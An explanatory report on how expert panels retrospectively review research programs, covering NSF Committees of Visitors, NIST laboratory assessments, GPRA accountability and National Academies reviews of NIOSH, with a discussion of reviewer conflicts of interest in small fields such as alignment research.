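# Expert panels and Committees of Visitors: judging a research program after the fact when the field is small

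## What is a retrospective panel review, and why do funders use it?

A retrospective review assesses research that a funder has already paid for, whether finished or still under way. It usually covers a program, which is a set of grants or projects run under one budget and one aim. The funder brings together a panel of outside experts, gives them a charge (the written questions they are to answer) and asks for a report. The panel only advises; agency managers and the legislators above them decide how to respond.

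Retrospective review takes its people and many of its habits from peer review, which usually deals with a single paper or proposal. A journal editor asks a few specialists whether a paper is sound enough to publish, and a funder asks specialists whether a proposal deserves money. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), according to the National Academies' *Awarding Major Projects*, a program director generally sends a proposal to at least three outside experts, usually four to eight, or puts it before a panel, and then makes a recommendation that higher officials can reverse. These experts are guessing about work that nobody has done yet, whereas a retrospective panel can examine the record. But the panel must judge a whole collection of awards, including the ones that came to nothing, and it may also have to judge the program director who sought the experts' advice on proposals.

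### Three objects of judgment

A panel's charge can cover three things: how the funder ran its program, how good the work was, and what results followed.

A Committee of Visitors (COV) is a panel of outside experts that mainly examines how an NSF program is run, including how it chose and managed its awards. According to NSF's web page *Committees of Visitors*, these panels assess the quality and integrity of program operations and the technical and managerial aspects of proposal decisions about every four years.

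Reviews of the laboratories at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, focus mainly on the quality of the work. For the 2008 round, NIST asked its panels to compare the technical merit of laboratory programs with the state of the art worldwide, and to say whether facilities, equipment and staff were adequate. As a separate item, it asked how far the programs had achieved their stated objectives and intended impact. NIST has also given part of the work of assessing results to economists. According to the National Academies, an office within the institute estimates the rate of return on selected successful programs, while the expert panels assess technical quality and relevance. Because the estimates cover only successful programs, they are of little help in judging the average program.

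Judging a program's results is very different from checking its procedures, as an early attempt shows. In a report to the House of Representatives, the National Science Board (1977), which governs NSF, examined how much NSF had contributed to major advances of the previous 20 years. NSF staff asked 119 scientists in astronomy, chemistry, earth sciences and mathematics to list the most significant innovations in their fields. Sixty-seven sent lists, naming 426 innovations in total, and the staff kept the 85 that at least two people had named. They then searched the grant files for the investigators. NSF had at least partly supported 50 percent of the advances in mathematics, 35 percent in earth sciences, 29 percent in astronomy and 12 percent in chemistry.

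The Board took it as a good sign that those shares exceeded NSF's share of federal funding for basic research in each field. However, the study started from successes and worked backward, so it cannot show how many NSF grants led to no advance, and NSF was in effect evaluating itself. More usefully, the study found that only about half of the advances came directly from an explicit research proposal, while the rest arose unexpectedly or from a general line of research. Careful selection of proposals is therefore only loosely connected to important results, and a panel that has established one cannot assume the other.

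### Where the practice came from

Outside reviews of the NIST laboratories are the oldest of these arrangements. The National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government, have run them since 1959, when NIST was still the National Bureau of Standards. NIST's web page *National Academies* (2009, updated April 2026) lists assessments up to fiscal year 2025. In the 2004–2005 review, 153 unpaid experts took part, and most of them visited NIST three times in two years, according to the National Research Council's *Synopsis of the 2004-2005 Assessment*.

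At NSF the pressure came from Congress. In the mid-1970s Senator William Proxmire publicly ridiculed research grants he considered wasteful, and Congressman Robert Bauman proposed requiring NSF to get congressional approval for every grant. Congress held six days of hearings on NSF's peer review in July 1975, as *Golden Fleece 2.0?* (2014), a post on Patrick McCray's website, recounts. Nearly all the witnesses agreed that peer review was the best way to choose grants, but NSF had to answer the suspicion that an "old-boy network" was handing out the money in secret.

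NSF responded mostly by making its review process more open. The National Science Board reported in 1977 that NSF now published its reviewers' names every year, gave applicants the reviewers' comments verbatim but unsigned, and had a formal procedure for reconsidering rejections. NSF had also arranged for outside scientists to review each program's planning and award decisions periodically, much as COVs do now. The purpose was to reassure Congress and disappointed applicants that NSF was making its decisions properly. The Board addressed whether the research had produced benefits in the separate study of innovations.

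The *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* (Public Law 103-62) required federal agencies to set goals, measure their progress and report on it every year. The goals had to be "objective, quantifiable, and measurable" unless the White House budget office authorized another form, such as a written description of a minimally effective program.

Researchers reacted to the new accountability rules with "shock and disbelief", according to the policy scholar Susan Cozzens in *Are New Accountability Rules Bad for Science?* (1999). She lists three difficulties on which they soon agreed. Breakthroughs can't be scheduled, an agency's spending can't be matched to an outcome because the output of its grants mixes with work that others have paid for, and there is no numerical measure of research quality to set against measures of quantity. Agencies that tried numbers anyway set some odd targets.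 NASA, for example, undertook to supply four percent of the year's most important science stories as listed by the magazine *Science News*. NSF staff drafted plans that counted publications and students trained, but senior managers rejected them because they feared that researchers would turn out more papers at the expense of better ones.

There was also a dispute over what the Act was meant to evaluate. The budget office at first wanted to measure how efficiently agencies gave out money, and some grant-holders liked the idea. Others, including many in Congress, pointed out that administration takes only a small part of a granting agency's budget, so reviewing it leaves most of the money unexamined. NSF ended up with goals for both its administration and the research it funded. Cozzens reports that NSF also promised to direct its COVs, which until then had audited peer review, toward program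 results. NSF's present description of COVs covers only operations and proposal decisions, which suggests that this change did not last, at least as a formal part of their remit.

Congress substantially rewrote the Act in a January 2011 law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)* describes. The panels gained new importance under the earlier version of the Act and have continued since the rewrite.

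### Quality, relevance and leadership

In *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999), a National Academies committee gave the fullest defence of panels as a way to comply with the Act. Some people at the committee's workshops thought that agencies could quantify the useful outcomes of all research, including basic research, each year. Others thought this was hopeless and favoured responding to the law with something harmless, such as a list of an agency's top 100 discoveries of the year.

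The committee rejected both. It saw no great problem with applied research, because an agency that wants cheaper solar energy can track the cost of solar cells against milestones every year. Basic research is harder to assess this way because its practical uses appear late and in unexpected places. The committee's main example was the Global Positioning System, whose atomic clocks rest on I. I. Rabi's work on molecular beams in the late 1930s and on a method that Norman Ramsey invented in 1949. A reviewer at either time could have seen that the physics was excellent and that the United States led the field, but would have found no hint of satellite navigation. The research would have scored zero on a yearly count of practical outcomes, and a manager who relied on that count would have moved the money to something with quicker returns.

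The committee therefore proposed that experts judge ongoing basic research on three criteria and leave its practical outcomes to historical reviews covering decades and many programs.

| Criterion | Question | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | How good is the work compared with other work in the field? | Experts in the same field |
| Relevance | Does the work bear on the agency's mission? | Potential users, with experts from the field and from related fields |
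| Leadership | Is the work at the forefront worldwide? | An international panel |

The National Academies considered economic-impact studies, citation counts and patent counts as alternatives to expert review, and concluded in their report's chapter on measurement that these lack its rigor. An expert still has to decide whether a citation or a patent means anything. The National Academies recommended using such figures to supplement expert review.

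The objection to yearly outcome counts is hard to answer, and the delay between Rabi's work and satellite navigation illustrates it well. The claim that present quality and leadership are good predictors of eventual usefulness has weaker support. The committee argued from history, and the cases it described are ones that turned out well. Testing the prediction would require comparing what became of programs that panels once rated high and low. The National Academies also had an interest in the answer, since they had been running panels of this kind for NIST for 40 years.

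Two years later, a second panel reviewed what five large research agencies had done with the advice. The National Academies' *Implementing the Government Performance and Results Act for Research* (2001) reported that all five used expert panels and found quality and relevance workable criteria, but most did not assess leadership. Congress and the budget office wanted a clearer account of how the agencies checked their evaluations. The agencies had not yet seen their reporting affect Congress's decisions about their budgets.

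### The most knowledgeable and the most independent

In 1999, the National Academies asked agencies to balance "the most knowledgeable and the most independent individuals" when choosing reviewers, which is the hardest part of their recommendations to carry out. The Academies acknowledged concerns about conflict of interest and elitism, but said they were confident that careful planning could deal with them. They left the procedures to each agency.

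In a large field, finding knowledgeable, independent reviewers is mostly a matter of effort, because for any program there will be people who know the methods thoroughly and have never met the grantees. It is harder in a small field, where people learn the work in detail by doing it, and in the process write papers together, train each other's students and apply to the same funders. A close reviewer, who works on the same problems, usually has ties to the people under review, while a distant reviewer, who comes from another field or community, has fewer ties but knows less about the work.

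A retrospective review of a whole program is much harder to staff than the peer review that selected its projects, because more people can have a tie to at least one of the grantees than to a single applicant. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 20 grantees and that a qualified outsider has a 10 percent chance of a serious tie to any one of them. For a single proposal, 90 percent of outsiders would be free of ties. For the whole program, if the chances are independent, the share falls to 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent, so a field of 60 qualified people would contain about seven without a tie. Real ties cluster, which would leave somewhat more people free. If the chance of each tie were only 1 percent, about 82 percent of outsiders would have no tie to anyone in the program.

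Agencies have had trouble with both the independence and the expertise of reviewers. The National Academies noted in 2001 that the Office of Naval Research relied on its electrochemistry program's own monitor to evaluate the program. The monitor met the grantees every year and knew the research in more detail than anyone else. In such cases, agency administrators vouch for the reviewer's independence, which is unlikely to satisfy a sceptical outsider. By contrast, the National Academies report that NSF drew criticism for having too few earthquake researchers on the review panel when it chose a site for an earthquake engineering center.

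A conflict of interest is a tie or stake that could sway a reviewer's judgment, or would look to a reasonable observer as if it could. In a small field, at least four kinds of reviewer may have one.

A collaborator of the people under review shares in their reputation and will probably want to work with them again, so the likely error is leniency. A competitor gains if their standing falls, which points toward harshness. But competitors in a small field often live on the same budget line, and a damning report on the program could cost them their own funding, so a competitor may be hard on particular projects and gentle about the program as a whole. A grantee of the funder has reason to spare the funder, above all on the question of how well it ran the program. (An applicant whom it turned down has the opposite reason.)

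A reviewer who holds a rival theory may have no money or friendship at stake but still has an intellectual conflict, meaning a stake in a theory or approach being right or wrong. Such a reviewer is likely to undervalue work whose success would count against their own, but may also be the person best placed to notice an assumption that everyone inside the program shares. Conflict rules tend to cover more visible ties. NSF's restrictions on proposal reviewers, as the National Academies listed them, ruled out a project's collaborators and consultants, people from the applicant's institution, and relatives, but left competitors and rival theorists to the program director's discretion.

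These directions of error are what we would expect from reviewers' motives, but early data on a related question showed little sign of favoritism. An internal NSF study of 75,290 proposal reviews from fiscal year 1974, which the National Science Board cited to Congress, found that ratings hardly depended on whether the reviewer and applicant came from similar places or from institutions of similar standing. The study is poor evidence about collaborators or rivals, though, because two people can share a region and institutional rank without having met.

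This problem is acute in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The field is small, it has few funders, and many of its members have ties to one another. It is also split into research agendas, each defined by a shared problem and a shared approach to it, so a reviewer with no personal or financial tie to a program may still have a stake in whether its agenda succeeds.

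## How does a Committee of Visitors work?

The members of a COV read NSF's own files on individual proposals, including those that NSF turned down. These files contain what reviewers and staff wrote about each proposal, and people outside the agency do not normally see them. Much of the public information about how COVs work in practice comes from the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Committees of Visitors* (2003), which covers the reviews held in fiscal year 2001.

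A COV mostly checks how program officers (also called program directors) have used their wide discretion. Reviewers' scores cannot determine which proposals to fund, because too many proposals score well. In fiscal year 2004 more than 72 percent of proposals had an average score of at least "good/very good", but NSF had money for fewer than 25 percent, according to the National Science Board's *National Science Foundation's Merit Review System* (2005). Program officers choose among the strong proposals by considering risk, region, type of institution and the balance of the whole portfolio. The division directors who typically review their recommendations also work for NSF, whereas a COV brings in people from outside the agency.

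### One review from start to finish

A review begins with the charge. In 2001 a central office at NSF wrote a standard set of questions, known as the template, and the directorate that ran the programs (one of NSF's main branches, such as Engineering or Geosciences) could add its own. The directorate also decided how many programs a COV would cover. In the auditors' sample, one COV covered a single fellowship program for postdoctoral researchers and another covered 26 programs in computing. No COV that year met for more than three days, so a panel that took 26 programs one at a time, in eight-hour days, would have had less than an hour for each. Under NSF's *Core Questions and Report Template for FY 2008*, a directorate could ask for one set of answers about a whole cluster of programs, or for separate answers about its parts, which took longer but gave more detail.

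The directorate then brings together outside experts from universities, industry and government. As NSF stated its membership rule in 2017, at least 25 percent of them must serve on no NSF advisory committee and must not have applied to the program for five years. (In February of that year the National Science Board's oversight committee scheduled a session on the role of COVs in merit review.)

Under this rule, the other 75 percent can include recent applicants to the program, current grantees, people whose proposals were rejected, and members of the directorate's advisory committee. A COV of five, the smallest size in 2001, would need two members who met the condition. A COV of 25, the largest, would need seven, leaving 18 places for applicants and advisers. NSF's separate list of disqualifying ties can still bar a member from particular files.

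The rule ensures that nobody in the 25 percent has a recent proposal of their own among the files under review, which go back three or four years. But it covers only a member's own dealings with NSF. Someone who trained with a grantee, writes papers with one or defends a rival theory still counts toward the 25 percent if their own funding comes from elsewhere. In a small field where nearly everyone applies to the same program, NSF would have to look abroad, in industry or in neighbouring fields to fill the 25 percent.

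The National Science Board later passed a resolution to add outside experts in "broader impacts" to the panels, according to its *Committee on Oversight Open report*, which covers 2020 to 2022. "Broader impacts" is NSF's term for a project's benefits to society, one of the two criteria on which it judges proposals, along with intellectual merit.

The committee then reviews a sample of files. In 2001, NSF's guidelines required the sample to include proposals that NSF had funded, declined or returned as inappropriate, proposals that applicants had withdrawn, and some borderline cases. The declined and borderline files are especially useful because a panel that saw only funded proposals could judge whether they were good, but not whether the program had passed over better ones. Even with the declined files, the panel cannot know what those projects would have achieved.

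The guidelines did not require statistical sampling, and the auditors found that methods varied within and among directorates. Suppose a program decided 400 proposals and mishandled 20 of them. A COV that read 40 files at random would have about an 88 percent chance of drawing at least one of the 20. If the program had mishandled only four, the chance would fall to about a third. If staff picked the files, nobody could calculate the chance, and finding no problems in 40 files would be weaker evidence that the program had handled the other 360 properly. By 2008 readers could at least see what a report's conclusions were based on, because the template had a space where staff recorded how many files the COV had reviewed, how many actions the program had taken in the period, and how the files had been selected.

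At the meeting, members go through the files, which NSF staff call jackets. A jacket usually holds the individual reviews, the summary from any review panel, the program officer's analysis and staff notes. In 2008, members had to answer a list of questions about the files with yes, no, "data not available" or "not applicable", and add comments. They said whether reviewers had given substantive reasons for their ratings, whether the file explained the decision, and whether the applicant had also received an explanation. They also judged whether the program had used qualified reviewers and had recognized and resolved conflicts of interest. NSF also wanted their view on how quickly applicants received decisions. Its target was to tell 70 percent of applicants the outcome within six months.

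A careful scientist from almost any field could answer many of these questions from the files, but others require knowledge of the research. Members had to say whether the overall quality of the funded projects was appropriate, and whether the program had a suitable balance of innovative work, disciplines, new investigators and types of institution. They could answer only "appropriate", "not appropriate" or "data not available", and NSF gave them no benchmark or comparison program. Nearly all the useful information in this part of a report is therefore in the comments.

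The COV then writes its report, usually with recommendations, and the directorate has to reply in writing with the actions it plans to take. In the auditors' sample, every COV but one received a reply, and the exception covered programs NSF was phasing out. NSF makes the reports public, but they are not allowed to include details of declined proposals, so an outsider can read that a COV found a program's rejections well reasoned but cannot check this against the files.

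The directorate under review has a large part in its own review, since it convenes the panel, groups the programs, adds questions and supplies most of the background material. The auditors suggested letting the chair see a list of the files in advance and propose which ones to examine. This would take almost no effort, and the choice of files would no longer be the directorate's alone.

### Costs, and what became of the advice

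In fiscal year 2001 NSF convened 18 COVs, which reviewed 92 of its roughly 220 programs. Each had 5 to 25 outside experts and met for one to three days. NSF spent over $471,000 on members' compensation and travel and estimated that its staff put in more than 11,000 hours. The averages per COV were about $26,000 and 610 staff hours. The 92 programs accounted for $1.1 billion of NSF's $4.5 billion that year, so compensation and travel came to about four cents for every $100 under review. Staff time was probably the larger cost, since 11,000 hours is more than five people working full time for a year.

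The auditors concluded that COVs were useful to NSF. They examined 11 of the 18 COVs closely, choosing them by judgment rather than at random. They interviewed 25 program managers and 11 division directors, but only four COV members, by telephone. Their conclusion therefore rests mostly on what the people under review said about COVs.

Some of what the managers said is still convincing. They described preparing for the visit as arduous, but said it forced them to consider the program as a whole, which they otherwise had little time to do. One noticed gaps in the program's coverage, and another made the program's collection of awards more coherent. Those benefits came from the preparation, so they did not depend on the visitors being especially expert or independent.

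The 11 reports contained more than 170 recommendations. About half concerned the review of proposals, about a quarter program management, and most of the rest the COV process itself. The auditors followed up on 40. Managers said they had acted on 24 and had considered the other 16, but decided either that the action was not feasible or that they were already doing something similar.

One COV, for example, asked for better records of applicants' past accomplishments. A section head designed a form for this, and all the program officers in the division adopted it. Another COV recommended that a division fund more high-risk projects. The managers said this was difficult because, with limited money, they could fund them only at the expense of proposals with higher scores.

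Action on 60 percent of non-binding recommendations is a good rate, if the figure is right. The auditors had to rely on the managers' accounts for most of it, because very few managers had kept written records of what they did. In addition, 6 of the 25 program managers and 5 of the 11 division directors had not held their posts during the 2001 reviews. The figure also counts a new form and a change in research direction equally. The two examples fit the suspicion that a COV can change paperwork more easily than what a program funds, although two cases are too few to establish it.

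The Inspector General recommended that NSF record what it did about each COV recommendation, or why it did nothing, and give the record to the next COV before it met. Some managers had objected that a tracking system would add bureaucracy, or that advice was not binding and needed no enforcement. NSF accepted the Inspector General's recommendation anyway. By 2008 the template included a question about how the program had responded to the previous COV.

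### Judging results from selected successes

The second half of the audit is more critical. From fiscal year 1999, NSF used COVs as one source of evidence for its yearly reports under the Government Performance and Results Act. In 2001, NSF told each COV to agree on how far past awards had served three goals, called People, Ideas and Tools. Members also had to rate several indicators under each goal and justify their ratings with examples.

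Many reports were missing ratings. All 11 COVs in the sample rated Ideas, but one did not rate People and one did not rate Tools. For every indicator under Ideas, at least three of the 11 gave no proper rating. PricewaterhouseCoopers, an NSF contractor, found that for 6 of 11 indicators about 30 percent of the COV and advisory committee reports had no explicit rating, and thought this left too little information for an unequivocal finding of success. In its performance report, NSF admitted only that limitations "may exist". The auditors suggested that members may have read the instructions differently or run short of time, and that staff may have been unwilling to press them for fear of compromising the members' independence.

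For fiscal year 2002, NSF asked a single outside committee to judge its overall performance. NSF gave the committee the COV reports and about 800 summaries of notable results, called "nuggets", which program officers had picked from more than 20,000 active awards. The committee concluded that NSF had achieved all of its strategic goals. It had access to other files but relied heavily on the COV reports and the nuggets, and it expressed concern about how NSF chose the nuggets.

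The Inspector General objected that the nuggets showed only how the chosen projects had performed, and that NSF risked misleading readers about the rest. It preferred a stratified random sample, in which NSF would draw awards at random from each part of the portfolio. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University had made the same complaint, calling the nuggets "selected anecdotes".

NSF replied that a selected sample could mislead the committee only by making it find too little achievement, because it had not seen enough of it. If 800 good examples are enough to show significant achievement, NSF argued, looking at more awards cannot change that conclusion.

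This argument is valid for the question NSF had set, which was whether its portfolio as a whole contained significant achievements. But that was a very easy test, because an agency could pass it even after spending most of its money on failed or mediocre projects. Anyone who wants to know how a typical award turned out, or whether one program did better than another, needs the random sample. The Board's 1977 study of innovations had the same limitation.

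In 2003 the committee called selection by program staff, combined with outside review, "appropriate, reasonable and useful", but asked for a more even spread across directorates. IBM Business Consulting Services, which NSF had hired to check the process, calculated that the awards behind that year's 875 nuggets were worth at least a third of the money NSF had committed to its three goals for the year. Even a sample that large can be unrepresentative if the people choosing it are looking for successes.

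In its reply to the audit, NSF said that COVs based their conclusions on a statistical sampling of awards, declined proposals and withdrawals. That is hard to reconcile with the auditors' finding that NSF's guidelines required no such sampling. Some directorates may have sampled voluntarily, but the committee could not assume that every COV report before it rested on a random sample. NSF agreed to explain its selection of nuggets in future reports, though it rejected the charge that its credibility was at stake.

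### When NSF asked about results, and when it stopped

In its 2008 template, NSF still gave COVs their second task, assessing results, but asked for comments instead of ratings. The goals had become Discovery, Learning and Research Infrastructure, and members could consider advances that had appeared since the previous review, however old the original award. NSF staff supplied "highlights" to help them, so the Inspector General's objection to nuggets also applied to the COVs' evidence on results, unless members looked for disappointing projects themselves.

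An archived copy of NSF's web page *Committee of Visitors (COV)* from September 2012 still included results in the charge. NSF's *Core Questions and Report Template for FY 2014* left them out and limited the report to "the integrity and efficiency of the processes related to proposal review". Earlier documents had listed two areas of judgment, the running of the program and the results of its awards. In 2014 NSF kept the phrase "two areas" and split the old first area into two, in the middle of a sentence. NSF's present web page has the same two areas, more neatly worded.

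| Date | What NSF asked about research results | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before fiscal 1999 | Nothing as a standard part of the charge | None |
| Fiscal 2001 | People, Ideas, Tools | Consensus ratings, with examples |
| Fiscal 2008 | Discovery, Learning, Research Infrastructure | Written comments, with examples |
| September 2012 | Contribution to NSF's mission and goals | Comments |
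| Fiscal 2014 | Nothing as a standard part of the charge | None |
| August 2026 | Nothing as a standard part of the charge | None |

COVs' standing duty to assess results therefore lasted roughly 14 years. NSF gave no reason in the 2014 template for ending it. The 2003 audit suggests a plausible one: panels had three days at most and struggled to complete the ratings, and their information about results came largely from the staff. Ending the duty had a drawback, however, because under the old charge the same people who had read the rejected proposals also looked at what the accepted ones had produced, so they could at least ask whether the program's choices had turned out well.

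A directorate may still add its own questions, and in 2014 NSF kept an optional section on the balance of the portfolio. For that section, the program had to give the COV a statement of its portfolio goals. This improved on the 2008 version, in which members had to decide whether a balance was "appropriate" without necessarily knowing what the program was aiming for.

### COVs in late 2026

COVs used to be subcommittees of standing advisory committees. Each directorate had an advisory committee that typically met twice a year to advise on its programs, according to NSF's 2019 budget documents. On April 15, 2025, NSF abolished most of these committees under President Trump's February executive order to reduce the federal bureaucracy. NSF (2025) listed 12 abolished committees, including those for biology, computing, engineering, geosciences, mathematics and physical sciences, social sciences,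 and STEM education. Five committees remain because a statute requires them. Two deal with prizes, and the others with astronomy and astrophysics, equal opportunity, and technology and partnerships.

NSF told the members by email that their committees "have fulfilled the purposes for which they were established", according to *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025) from FABBS, a federation of scientific societies in the behavioral and brain sciences. Former advisers disagreed and in June 2025 asked NSF, Congress and the National Science Board to bring the committees back. In their letter, published in NASA Watch's *NSF Advisory Committee letter* (2025), they described the committees as a source of public accountability as well as expertise. FABBS had regularly attended meetings of two of the committees and found them largely open to the public. COV members spend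 much of their time on confidential files, so the parent committee's meeting was the more natural place for outsiders to hear a program discussed.

Other agencies were also closing committees by March 2025, including NASA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the US Geological Survey, according to *Agencies Closing Science Advisory Committees* (McKenzie, 2025). Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services disbanded 77 advisory boards in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, compared with two in fiscal year 2024. Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board* reports that 152 advisory committees were eliminated at science agencies.

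The National Science Board was the other important source of outside oversight for COVs. In 2003, NSF credited the Board with introducing them, and the Board had continued to adjust the process. NSF changed its rules for reviewing proposals in December 2025, so a COV covering several years will now find files from before and after the change. The Board took up a broader reform of merit review on February 25, 2026, according to the agenda in NSF's *National Science Board Meeting* (2026). In its *COSSA Webinar MR Briefing Slides* (2026), the Board proposed reviewers from a wider range of disciplines and regions, suitable metrics for evaluating whole portfolios, and stronger transparency and accountability at NSF.

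On April 24, 2026, the White House dismissed all 22 members of the Board by email. At first it gave no reason and did not say whether it would replace them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics blast Trump's purge of National Science Board* (2026). It later cited a 2021 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Arthrex*, which it said raised doubts about whether people the Senate has not confirmed can exercise the Board's powers, and said it wanted to work with Congress to update the statute. Duke law professor Jeff Powell was puzzled by this explanation in NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026), since firing the members would not fix a defect in how the law provides for their appointment.

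It is unclear whether COVs still meet. In August 2026 NSF's web page described them in the present tense but gave no dates for past or future reviews. NSF's *Proposal Review Panels*, a schedule of closed meetings from late November 2026 to February 2027, has no entry labelled as a COV. This is only weak evidence that the reviews have stopped, because the schedule is for panels that assess proposals, and NSF may announce COVs elsewhere or not at all.

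NSF also has fewer people to prepare the reviews. Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* reports that the agency lost 18.3 percent of its workforce between September 2024 and October 2025. According to the article, NSF's chief management officer said in February 2026 that the remaining staff of about 1,300 was "too low". He also planned to cut the number of calls for proposals from more than 200 to 100 or fewer. If NSF merges programs along with the calls, each COV will have to cover a wider range of research.

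In September, NSF's leadership promised in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) to strengthen the agency's ability to "measure, learn from, and improve how we evaluate and support science". COVs would be an obvious way to do some of this. But in most directorates a COV would no longer have a parent committee to report to, and NSF's web page does not name a replacement. The COV's report would presumably go straight to the managers whose decisions it had assessed.

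The reports have also become harder to find. In 2012 a reader could choose a directorate on NSF's website and go to its COV reports. The current page offers COV records for inspection and copying under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and gives an email address for enquiries. It helps to request the directorate's response and any record of later action along with the report, since the report alone does not show whether NSF followed the advice.

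## How do panels judge what the research achieved?

A panel that grades results has to decide how far the program caused them, what to do about results that have not appeared yet, and what counts as good. COVs had little time to consider these questions when NSF asked them about results, but other reviewers have made judging results their main task. The National Academies graded eight programs of the US occupational safety institute partly by their effect on workers. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across Europe, grades finished projects by their scientific importance. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades university research by discipline, using publications and written accounts of how people have used the work.

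### How the National Academies run a study

A study begins with a statement of task, the Academies' name for a charge. The Academies' staff and boards draft it with the sponsor, usually the agency that is paying, and agree on the study's length and cost. According to the National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies, a committee of the governing board must then approve the task. The committee often asks for changes and occasionally turns a study down. An agency under review therefore helps write the questions but cannot decide them alone.

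The Academies appoint the committee. Its members serve as individual experts and do not represent their employers. With few exceptions, the committee gathers information in public meetings, and anyone can inspect the written material that outsiders submit. It deliberates and drafts its report in private.

A second set of experts then reads the draft. They check that the committee has answered its charge without going beyond it, and that the evidence supports the findings. The committee must reply to every comment but doesn't have to agree, and independent monitors examine the replies. The sponsor cannot suggest changes. When the report comes out, the Academies publish the reviewers' names.

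This gives the agency much less control than an NSF directorate has over its own COV. The people who do the second reading can spot a conclusion that the draft does not support, but they will find it harder to notice evidence that the committee never received.

### Grading research by its effect on workers

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies injuries and illnesses caused by work. In September 2004 it hired the National Academies to review its research programs, according to the Academies' *Evaluating Occupational Health and Safety Research Programs*. The original plan, according to an earlier Academies document, was to review up to 15 programs in five years. The Academies completed eight reviews, covering hearing loss, mining, farming and fishing, respiratory diseases, protective equipment, traumatic injury, construction, and on-site investigations of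 health hazards.

A committee of 14 wrote a common method, called the framework, and the National Academies appointed a separate committee of about ten people for each program. The NIOSH committees included researchers, specialists in program evaluation, and people from unions and industry. Users of the research served as full members, whereas in 2001 the Academies had complained that agencies' documents did not clearly identify any users among their reviewers.

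The framework is a logic model, which traces the path from funding to safer workplaces. Funding and staff are the inputs to activities such as experiments and monitoring. These activities produce outputs, including papers, guidelines and new equipment. If a regulator, employer or union acts on these outputs, that is an intermediate outcome. The end outcome is fewer injuries, illnesses or hazardous exposures.

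Each committee first listed the main hazards in the field and compared its list with the program's goals. Without this step, a program that chose easy or unimportant goals would look good for meeting them. The committee then gave the program two whole-number scores, following the National Academies' framework.

| Score | Relevance | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | High-priority research, with strong efforts to get it used | Major contributions to health and safety |
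| 4 | High-priority research with some such efforts, or priority research with strong efforts | Some contributions |
| 3 | High-priority research with no such efforts, priority research with less than strong efforts, or lesser priorities with strong efforts | No accepted outcomes yet, but improvements are likely |
| 2 | Lesser priorities, without strong efforts | No accepted outcomes yet, and only limited use is likely |
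| 1 | Not focused on priorities | No use, now or probably later |

A committee could also decide that a program was too young for an impact score.

The relevance scale combines what a program studies with how hard it tries to get the findings used, so two very different programs can both score a 3. One might study the most serious hazards but make no effort to tell employers about them, while the other studies minor hazards and publicizes its findings energetically. The first program should hire people to spread its findings, and the second should change its research. Their managers couldn't learn this from the score, which is why the framework also required a written explanation.

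The framework did not score scientific quality separately. Its designers thought that the relevance and impact scores already covered it, since poor research is less likely to produce significant outcomes. This is only partly convincing, because a regulator can adopt a weak finding for convenience, and employers can ignore excellent research that is expensive to act on.

### Crediting the program, and waiting for results

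NIOSH cannot make regulators, employers or workers act on its findings, so accidents may fall for reasons unrelated to the research, or stay high despite it. Under their statement of task, the committees had to determine whether NIOSH deserved credit for a change or other factors explained it.

The National Academies gave panels a workable test. A program had made a major contribution if the improvements would not have happened when they did without its efforts. The program did not have to be solely responsible, and it was enough to have made a change happen sooner.

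Applying the test requires evidence about what would have happened otherwise, which the committees often lacked. To credit NIOSH with a decline in killings at work, a committee would need to know whether homicide was falling everywhere. The National Academies used this example to show what was missing from the material NIOSH supplied. The test also lets several organizations claim the same success. If a new safety rule needed both NIOSH's measurements and a union's campaign, NIOSH and the union could each truthfully say that the rule would not have come when it did without their work. That is acceptable when a committee grades one program, but adding up the successes of several programs may count the same success more than once.

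Many results were also years away. According to the framework, about 90 percent of identified deaths from work-related causes come from diseases such as cancer that appear decades after exposure. The committees could therefore count a fall in exposure as evidence that illness would fall, provided the link between the substance and the disease was well established, as with asbestos and lung cancer. They could also count a new regulation likely to reduce exposure as an intermediate outcome.

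The substitutes are only as good as the science linking them to the final benefit. A committee can easily infer fewer cancers from less asbestos dust, because that link is well established. In a field where nobody has established which measurable change leads to the final benefit, a panel that accepts an early sign of success is relying on the theory it should be testing.

The impact scale handled the remaining uncertainty sensibly by capping programs with no recorded outcomes at 3, however promising their work. The top two scores required a change outside the laboratory. For lower scores, the committee was forecasting impact. Under the framework, a well-run study with a negative result could also be valuable because it closes off an unproductive line of research.

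### What the committees had to work with

Program staff assembled an "evidence package" for each committee, and some ran to more than 900 pages. Members found most of the material substantive, but some of it was "more positive than critical", according to the National Academies. Some members worried that the packages gave little detail on projects with fewer outcomes. NSF's nuggets have the same weakness, but the NIOSH committees were better able to correct it because they asked for more information, heard from employers, unions and regulators, and sometimes visited the laboratories.

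The committees still missed things. Research on hearing protectors was relevant to five programs, but no committee examined it thoroughly. Many packages contained little about NIOSH's grants to outside researchers. The committees had no time to properly survey the people who used NIOSH's findings, and some got few meaningful replies to their online requests for comment.

Many members thought that a scoring scale of five whole numbers could not convey a detailed judgment, and some feared that a low score would lead to budget cuts. The White House budget office was rating federal programs at the time, so the fear was reasonable, although NIOSH's leaders said their main aim was improvement. The designers considered allowing decimals but decided against it, partly because decimals would imply more accuracy than was possible. NIOSH staff reported that the prospect of a score motivated the people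 preparing the evidence. That is a benefit, but the same prospect would also motivate them to present the program favorably.

The contract allowed nine months and usually three meetings. Two committees finished on time, two more took up to a year, and the other four took 15 to 17 months. The delays disrupted NIOSH's budget planning. After the eight reviews, the Academies recommended allowing 12 to 14 months and four meetings, except perhaps for small programs.

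The committees were much more willing to recommend extra work than to recommend stopping anything. NIOSH staff said this was little help to an institute with a fixed budget. The Academies suggested that a committee with more than ten recommendations should discuss which ones matter most, but did not want it to treat current funding as fixed. Asking for more research has no downside for a reviewer, who in a small field may benefit from it.

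### The scores, and what NIOSH did next

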